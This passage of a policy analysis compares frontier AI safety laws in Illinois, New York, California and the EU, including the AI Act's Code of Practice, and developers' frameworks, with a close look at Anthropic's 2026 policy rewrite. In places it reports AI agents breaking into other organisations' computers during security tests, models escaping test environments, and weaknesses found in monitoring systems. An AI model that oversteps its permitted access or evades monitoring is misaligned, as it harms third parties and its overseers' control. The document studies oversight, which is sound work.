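Illinois requires independent audits, a stronger outside check than New York or California requires. Bills in those two states would add other outside checks. They vary in whether the outsider checks that a developer follows its framework (compliance) or that its safeguards are good enough (sufficiency).

| Measure | What it would add | What it checks | Status |
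|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Compliance | Law, in effect from the start of 2027 |
| New York A11636 | Annual report by an outside verifier | Compliance, and whether the framework is clear | Went to an Assembly committee on 29 July 2026 |
| New York S10456 | Minimum standards for frameworks | Sufficiency | Went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies that certify developers | Sufficiency, for developers that volunteer | Did not become law in 2025 |
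| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors | The auditors, not the developers | Did not become law in 2025 |

The Paypers describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar to the New York and California laws, with compliance audits added. Audits would make breaches much easier to find. The Midas Project had to infer from OpenAI's published documents that the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex were missing, while an auditor inside the company could have checked. But if a developer follows a framework that promises little, the audit report will still be favourable. People who read only the conclusion may take it as a sign that the models are safe, as they might have done with the approved oil-spill plans in the Gulf.

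New York's A11636, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), would create one such check by requiring each large developer to hire a third-party verifier every year. The verifier would report any breach of the framework, whether the developer had redacted more than the act allows, and whether its public statements were inconsistent with the verifier's findings. The verifier would also identify where the framework needs "additional clarity and detail" before anyone can assess compliance. A verifier who read OpenAI's passage on high cyber risk should have questioned it before a release depended on it.

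The developer would choose and pay the verifier, which gives it a reason to choose a lenient one. To limit this, the bill would bar the developer from making payment depend on the results and bar either company from having a financial stake in the other. From 2029 the developer could use only verifiers that DIGIT had accredited, and DIGIT could stop verifiers' staff from taking jobs with a frontier developer for a time afterwards. The verifier would see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary. It would publish a summary within 60 days, and DIGIT or the Attorney General could read the whole report on request.

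These precautions are sensible, but they only protect the honesty of a limited assessment. The bill does not require the verifier to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. In that respect it requires less than the early print of the RAISE bill, whose audit would have covered the ban on unreasonable risk.

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, took the opposite course. Its 2025 version would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would have had some protection against lawsuits over injury or damage. Because the organisations wrote the standards, they would have decided which safety measures were sufficient. But certification would have been voluntary, and developers could have looked for the organisation with the easiest standards. The main safeguard against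 that would have been the state's power to withdraw a designation.

AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. It did not require developers to commission audits, so its value would have depended on other laws that did. Any bill that had not become law when California's two-year session closed in November 2026 would have to start again.

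### Minimum standards for frameworks

Of the three New York and California bills that would test developers, only S10456 would set a compulsory standard written by someone other than the developers. Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced it in May 2026, less than two months after Hochul signed the amendment. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require DIGIT to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 requiring frameworks to meet minimum standards "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

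S10456 reuses the word "unreasonable" from the first text, but for a different purpose. The 2025 ban applied to deploying a model, and a court would have decided afterwards whether the risk was unreasonable. Under S10456, DIGIT would decide in advance what a framework needs to contain, so developers would know the standard before they released anything. The disadvantage is that a framework could meet every minimum and still miss a danger that no one at DIGIT thought of, a case the ban would have covered.

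The bill gives DIGIT no power to approve frameworks. Enforcement would probably rely on the existing penalty for failing to publish a compliant document, since a framework below the minimum would not comply. The Attorney General could then sue a developer over an inadequate framework, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act clearly allows. Braithwaite had also proposed minimum standards, but he wanted the legislature to set them.

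DIGIT would have to consult academics, civil society groups, the Attorney General and developers, and consider industry practice and international standards. It would also review the regulations every year to account for new science and any serious incidents. British regulators keep "relevant good practice" up to date in this way, and the approach would avoid fixing today's tests in a statute. But DIGIT, which hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, would have under two years to write standards that the industry has not settled.

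Gounardes's bill is also some evidence that section 1429 does not let DIGIT impose minimum standards, since he would have had less reason to propose them if it did. The evidence is not conclusive, because he may simply have wanted to turn a power into a duty with a deadline. A developer challenging an ambitious regulation would certainly cite the bill.

New York's legislative session runs through the end of 2026. If the Legislature doesn't pass A11636 and S10456 by then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

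### Federal pre-emption

All these laws depend on Congress leaving them in place. Under the US Constitution, Congress can pre-empt state law, either by passing a valid law that conflicts with it or by barring states from legislating on a subject. Congress was considering a block on state AI laws when New York's Senate voted on the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the US Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

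President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress through an executive order in December 2025, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's acts remain in force, or on course to take effect, unless Congress or a court decides otherwise. Companies could argue that laws consisting mainly of duties to publish violate the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. A law that set minimum standards for safeguards might be less exposed to that argument, since it would regulate what companies do.

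The differences between the state laws are developers' main complaint about them, but they are small and the requirements do not seem to conflict. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and only Illinois requires audits. A developer that writes its framework in the detail New York requires, reports incidents by New York's deadline and undergoes an Illinois audit would comply with much of all three laws.

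Under New York's act, DIGIT can designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's rules. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated federal rules satisfies the state's reporting duty, and breaking them then counts as breaking the state's. This option covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to write and follow its framework under state law.

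A federal statute could be at least as strong as the states' laws. *The Frontier Act*, a bill from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, uses definitions close to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The effect of any federal statute on the states would depend on whether it set a minimum that they could add to or replaced their laws. If it replaced them, New York could no longer adopt minimum standards of the kind Gounardes proposes.

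Congress does not appear to have passed either kind of statute. When Hochul launched the Binghamton centre on 10 November 2026, she complained that the federal government "fails to act". Later that month, the National Law Review was still advising developers to be ready for New York's act by 1 January 2027.

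## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to reduce the risks their models create and to describe how they handle those risks. The separate General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a detailed way to meet this duty. A company can refuse to sign the Code, but it still has to obey Article 55.

### The binding duty

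Article 55 applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Systemic risk is large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread through the many products other companies build on them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the threshold as 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. Article 55 has no revenue test, so a start-up with few customers can be subject to the full duty.

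CSET divides the article into four obligations. The provider must:

- test the model to find its systemic risks and help reduce them
- judge how serious those risks could be and reduce them
- keep a record of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from attack and theft.

Article 55's duty to mitigate systemic risks works like a goal-setting rule, but it does not specify how small the remaining risk must be. British safety law sets that limit with the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the first version of New York's RAISE Act set it with "unreasonable risk".

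Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission could not fine them until a year later.

### What signing the Code does

The Code, written by independent experts, appeared on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models have systemic risk.

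The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. CSET overstates the benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code is obeying the Act. The Act reserves the formal presumption for companies that meet harmonised European standards, which are a separate kind of document.

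A signatory could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still breach Article 55, whereas a developer that does the same under SB 53 has done most of what that law requires.

In September 2026 the Commission's list named 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were the large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many of the 21 are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter probably applies to fewer companies than have signed it.

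If Meta puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has the same duty as Google. It can write its framework in any form, but it has to persuade the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, that its methods are adequate. In practice, the AI Office may judge those methods against the Code anyway. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a company either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

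### The framework and the risk assessment

Under the first of the safety chapter's ten commitments, a signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework, the EU's name for a frontier AI framework. The framework must set out and justify the provider's criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, describe the safeguards that each risk level would require, and estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

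The provider must finalise the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The AI Office should therefore have about a week to read a provider's first framework before the model comes out, but it does not have to approve the framework. The provider must also send later versions to the AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why.

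The provider must assess at least once a year whether its framework is good enough for its models and whether it has followed the framework. It must do so sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are not acceptable.

The Code gives the regulator much more information than SB 53 does, but the public much less. A signatory only has to publish a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. The Midas Project, for example, could not have made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex from a summary that left out the disputed passage. The American laws partly make up for this, since California requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks regardless of the Code.

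The provider then has to work out what could go wrong. It must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving whole populations or powerful officials.

It must also look for other risks, such as those to privacy, democratic processes or the environment. This list is longer than those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A model that quietly swayed an election would probably not meet either American law's definition of catastrophic risk, because it would not cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage in one incident.

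For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". That flexibility is reasonable because no one can reliably quantify the chance of losing control of a model, but it makes companies' estimates hard to compare.

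### Outside evaluators

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess risks. The Code goes further and requires independent evaluators to test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe or the provider searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. To count as independent, evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or take instructions from it about their conclusions.

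Once the model is on the market, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version. The evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what users could do if they got past the filters, and to any written reasoning the model produces before it answers. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

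These are strong terms, but the provider still chooses the evaluators who test the model before release. It must explain its choice to the AI Office. The exception for models that are no riskier relies on comparison with a safe model. A model that was on sale before the Code appeared can count as safe for this purpose, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Providers may therefore compare new models with some that never went through the Code's own assessment.

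### The decision to release

Commitment 4 covers how a provider decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the provider defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, to serve as a warning. When comparing a model with the tiers, the provider must leave a safety margin for weak tests, future gains in capability and safeguards that might fail.

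The developer may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

For example, suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at biology. Its framework defines Tier 2 by how much a model helps people without specialist training on a harmless laboratory planning task that stands in for a dangerous one. A model reaches Tier 2 if volunteers who use it along with the internet have a success rate 20 percentage points higher than volunteers who use only the internet. The company sets a margin of 5 points, so it treats any model that raises the success rate by 15 points or more as Tier 2.

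In the first trial, 30 per cent of the volunteers succeed with the internet alone and 42 per cent with the model. This gain of 12 points is below the line, so the company could release the model with its usual safeguards. But it plans to sell the model with a tool that searches scientific papers, and under the Code it should take foreseeable additions like this into account. When it repeats the trial with the tool, 47 per cent succeed. This gain of 17 points is below 20 but within the margin.

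The company could now release the model without the search tool, if it is confident that customers will not add their own. It could also hold the model back until it has run a larger trial, or add the safeguards that its framework lists for Tier 2, such as a filter for dangerous questions and identity checks on researchers who need the filter switched off.

If the company adds the safeguards, it has to assess the model again with the filter in place and have testers try to get round it. If they succeed in 2 attempts out of 1,000, the company has to decide whether that is few enough, using criteria it wrote itself.

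Before release, the company writes a Model Report explaining in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margin is, and what would make the argument fail, such as someone publishing a reliable way past the filter. The report also includes test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can read the model's answers as well as the scores.

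The Model Report is similar to a nuclear safety case, but it arrives much later. The AI Office must have it by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has already sent its main reasons for releasing the model and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. By the time the AI Office decides that a 5-point margin is too small, customers may already be using the model. A nuclear licensee at a hold point has to wait for the regulator's consent.

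### Safeguards, security and responsibility

The Code gives examples of safety measures, such as filtering a model's answers or limiting early access to vetted users, but does not prescribe particular ones. It requires safeguards to be "appropriate" and strong enough to withstand people who try to defeat them.

The Code is more specific about theft. A provider's security has to protect against, among others, a group of about ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Companies cannot lower this minimum, so it is an external standard, probably the clearest one in the chapter. A provider is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

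The Code also requires the provider to assign responsibility for systemic risk throughout the company. The provider can do this by giving oversight to a board committee and naming a senior executive to monitor the risks. The executive must not also run research or product development. The arrangement resembles the independent compliance group that Braithwaite proposed, except that the executive has no duty to tell the regulator when management overrules a warning.

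### How far "state of the art" and "acceptable" are external standards

The Code words its quality standard differently for each part of the work, and some wordings leave the provider more freedom than others.

| What the standard applies to | The Code's word | Where its meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, and the methods of testing and estimating risk | State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice |
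| Safety mitigations | Appropriate | Whatever is suitable and necessary to reduce systemic risk |
| Security | Appropriate, to meet a set goal | A minimum list of attackers, and a list of measures or equivalents |
| The risk that remains | Acceptable | Criteria that the provider writes and justifies |

"State of the art" is an external standard, because a company can't meet it just by pointing to its own document. If other laboratories run trials with volunteers and a company relies on a multiple-choice test, an expert could testify that its methods are out of date. As written, the standard is higher than the British one, since ONR accepts good practice and does not require best practice.

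The Code's standard depends heavily on the industry. The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of frontier models accept as best, and there are only a few such providers. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry-led safety standards. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The companies' involvement is useful because they know more than anyone about testing these models, but it makes it harder for the standard to go far beyond what they already do.

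"State of the art" also mostly concerns methods, such as how to measure a risk, rather than how much risk is acceptable. In the biology example, a rival could run an equally good trial, get the same 17 points, and release its model with no extra safeguards because its own Tier 2 starts at 40.

The main objection from critics, including CSET, is that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, although people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. CSET is somewhat reassured that providers must set their criteria in advance and so cannot adjust them just before a release. But a provider can update its framework when it considers this appropriate, so the company in the example could raise its line from 20 points to 40 after seeing the result. It would have to record the reason and send the new version to the AI Office, which would be embarrassing, but the Code does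 not require it to wait for an answer.

The text offers some support for a stricter reading. A provider has to justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and there would be nothing to justify if "acceptable" only meant within the provider's own criteria. Signatories should also interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. The AI Office could therefore publish guidance on, for example, how large a safety margin should be, much as ONR publishes guides to what it considers adequate. But the guidelines the Commission issued alongside the Code mainly explain which models and companies the rules cover.

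The stricter reading seems better because it leaves no part of the sentence redundant. But until the AI Office or a court adopts it, providers are likely to make most decisions by their own criteria.

### The drafters' reasons and Meta's objection

The drafters said they left so much open because finding the most effective safety methods is "an evolving challenge", and they wanted the Code to encourage providers to improve on existing ones. They thought providers should consider adopting a cheaper method if another company can show that it works at least as well. They also wanted the effort to be proportionate to the risk, so a provider can use a simpler method if that is enough to rule the risk out conclusively. These familiar arguments for goal-setting rules explain why the Code does not prescribe tests, but they are a less convincing reason for not setting a tolerable level of risk, which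 need not change every time someone invents a better test.

Some companies objected that the Code was too demanding. When Meta refused to sign, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The objection about scope has some merit, since Article 55 does not mention board committees, forecasts of future models, or free access for outside evaluators.

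Signing the Code is voluntary, and the four short obligations need some explanation if companies are to follow them. But a voluntary code can gradually come to define what the law requires. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in November 2026 that the AI Act requires testing by outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires testing, but the explicit commitment to use outsiders is in the Code. A company that refused to sign because of that commitment could fairly question whether refusing had made any difference.

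### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission depended largely on companies' goodwill. That year OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic came under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model. According to IAPP, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

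The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now take four kinds of action against a provider.

- It can demand documents and information under Article 91.
- It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, under Article 92. It may do this if the information it received was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
- It can require changes under Article 93. If an evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce it. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
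- It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, presents the start of these powers as the end of a grace period. The powers are much stronger than any in the American laws. The 3 per cent limit exceeds the €15 million one when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers, and it must take into account a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

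The power to recall a model may matter more than the fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct problems will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks companies should worry more about having to stop using a system until they can prove that it complies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Regnier as saying on 11 September that it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

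These powers let the AI Office intervene, but a provider can put a model on sale without permission unless the Office notices a problem and acts. To help it notice problems, the Office opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on a provider's model. A separate tool for public complaints does not cover the duties of model providers, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project could not use it to report a weak framework.

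### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office had a test case almost immediately, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late July that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Foo (2026) reports that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public.

The first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent out its first requests for information (Mätzler). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says 29 August, which can't be right, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they were complying with copyright rules and to summarise their training data. The other required developers of some of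 the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release.

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that, according to Euronews, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but the AI Office had found them insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were new or the ones from August.

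On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By then every company had answered the August requests, and the AI Office was still studying the replies.

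Virkkunen's comments that week suggest that "investigation" was a loose description. She told reporters that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. She admitted that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, a regulator that relies on company reports will have trouble with events the companies have missed.

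### The dispute over testing

The AI Office may also lack the power to act on these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers say this puts testing outside the AI Office's powers.

A Commission official gave a different answer in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. One argument for this view is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Another is that Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its use.

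The lawyers' reading is still plausible. A company that meant to keep a model in a sealed environment was not conducting a real-world test in the ordinary sense. A model that no one has put on the market also does not obviously have a "provider". The Code covers development and both companies have signed it, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act. The exemption would help a company less if its model was already on sale when it escaped from a test.

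If the lawyers are right, the EU AI Act, like SB 53, would give regulators little power over a dangerous model that a company has not yet released. Punto Informatico suggests that the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes with the companies.

In an open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with the Act's other powers, including evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including the results of companies' own tests.

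## How developers' frameworks differ, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

California, New York and the EU leave most of a framework's content to the developer, so what these laws require in practice depends largely on what developers write. In February 2026 Anthropic used that freedom to withdraw the industry's best-known promise, which was to pause if it could not make its next models safe.

### Biological weapons in five frameworks

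Almost every large developer treats help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, so it is the easiest risk to compare. The table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version. OpenAI, for example, began rewriting its framework after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

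| Developer and version | Threshold | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve its present filters, access controls and security |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Release the model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, though it may adjust this if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
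| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The model significantly helps a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties | Release the model generally only after an internal body accepts a safety case, though its adherence may depend on whether rivals adopt similar rules |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model significantly helps with a defined attack (high), or uniquely enables one (critical) | Withhold release at the high level and stop development at the critical level |
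| xAI, August 2025 | Mainly scores on tests of dangerous knowledge | Keep the model's answer rate on restricted questions below 1 in 20 |

The thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe an attacker with little training or money. None of the three fixes in advance how much help is too much, so each decides for itself after seeing the test results.

xAI's rule is the easiest to check, because anyone with the list of questions can count the answers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely much more than most on numerical benchmarks. But an attacker might get what he needs from a series of innocent-looking questions that are not on the list, and the model would still pass.

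The verbs in a framework matter because SB 53 penalises a developer that does not follow it. Anthropic writes that it "will" maintain or improve its present safeguards, which include filters for dangerous content, checks on users who need the filters relaxed, and rewards for outsiders who find ways past them. It also writes that individuals and small teams should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. It expects to achieve this result but says that it "cannot make guarantees", whereas a goal-setting rule would hold the company to it.

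OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks use firm language about release but allow exceptions. If OpenAI released a dangerous model with weak safeguards and cited a rival's carelessness, a court enforcing OpenAI's framework would have to compare the two companies' safeguards before it could find a breach.

### What the surveys and scores measure

METR's survey, updated in December 2025, lists nine elements that frameworks commonly share, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting deployment or development, and the timing of tests. METR describes the last two elements, on oversight and on updating the policy, as "intentions". Like SB 53's ten matters, the list shows which subjects a framework covers, not how well it covers them. METR also warns that some frameworks differ substantially. NVIDIA's and Cohere's, for example, emphasise risks in particular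 fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published the same month, went further and scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The assessors took the criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, reasoning that people may expect similar assurance from AI companies. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

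The companies' total scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Most of the companies had neither set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate nor specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

The scores measure documents, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but describes the tests briefly will score badly. The choice and weighting of the criteria are also debatable. A numerical limit on risk makes sense in aviation, which has decades of accident records, but a developer that gave a yearly probability of losing control of its models would largely be guessing. Still, the gap between 35 and 52 per cent does not depend on the comparison with aviation, because other AI developers had already written the missing provisions.

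Assessors give developers higher scores for specific promises, but SB 53 discourages such promises by making them a possible source of liability.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability, called AI Safety Levels, and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, records that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

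Anthropic had already loosened many of the details. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and, as Anthropic (2026) still records on its policy page, found four lapses:

- It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy, although the policy arguably required it to amend the text first.
- Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
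- It had not designed one group of tests to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and nothing in the list suggests otherwise. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. The revised policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, because Anthropic did not think the science of testing could support a precise number. Both changes were defensible, but they removed two of the promises that outsiders could most easily have checked.

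In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that level to. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

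### What version 3.0 changed

The next version, 3.0, of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the whole policy. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what the company recommends for the whole industry. The stricter standards are among the recommendations, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

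In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. That means roughly a model that could do or dramatically speed up the work of a large, first-rate research team. For now, Anthropic applies this definition only to AI research.

If Anthropic trains such a model and cannot make a strong argument that its safeguards will contain the risk of a catastrophe, whether it must stop now depends on its rivals under version 3.0, while the earlier versions would have required it to stop regardless.

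- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make the argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.
- If even one rival has such a model and weak safeguards, Anthropic does not promise to delay.

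The last case is probably the most likely, because several companies release models of similar ability within months of one another. Anthropic would still have to explain publicly why it thought the benefits justified the risk. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, would both have to approve if its argument relied heavily on the risk that other developers were creating anyway.

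Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic's promise to report publicly on internal models goes further than California's SB 53, which lets a developer keep its assessments of them out of public view. In some cases, an outside reviewer must read a nearly complete version of the report and publish an opinion on its reasoning.

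Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are "not hard commitments", but some are specific. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its own filters on chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal, but it had published the test in advance.

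### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that two years had taught it much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Its main argument, set out in the policy itself, is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

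The argument has some force, since one company's pause does not reduce the danger from another company's model. But any developer can make the same argument. If each of five companies says it would pause if the others did, none pauses, and each can truthfully blame the other four. Anthropic's old promise was unusual because it did not depend on what other companies did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reserved the right to take their rivals' conduct into account, so the rewrite brought Anthropic closer to common practice.

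An Anthropic insider defended the rewrite in a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The insider predicted that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also implies, more importantly, that the promise to pause lasted only as long as the company wanted to keep it.

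Outsiders have been able to test some of Anthropic's claims since the rewrite. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The public would probably not have learned of such weaknesses under most other frameworks. But METR could only report its findings, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

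Anthropic does not claim this is the best arrangement. The same policy says that third parties, probably including national regulators, should decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and "which such arguments are adequate". ONR does something close to this when it assesses a safety case.

### Four more versions by July

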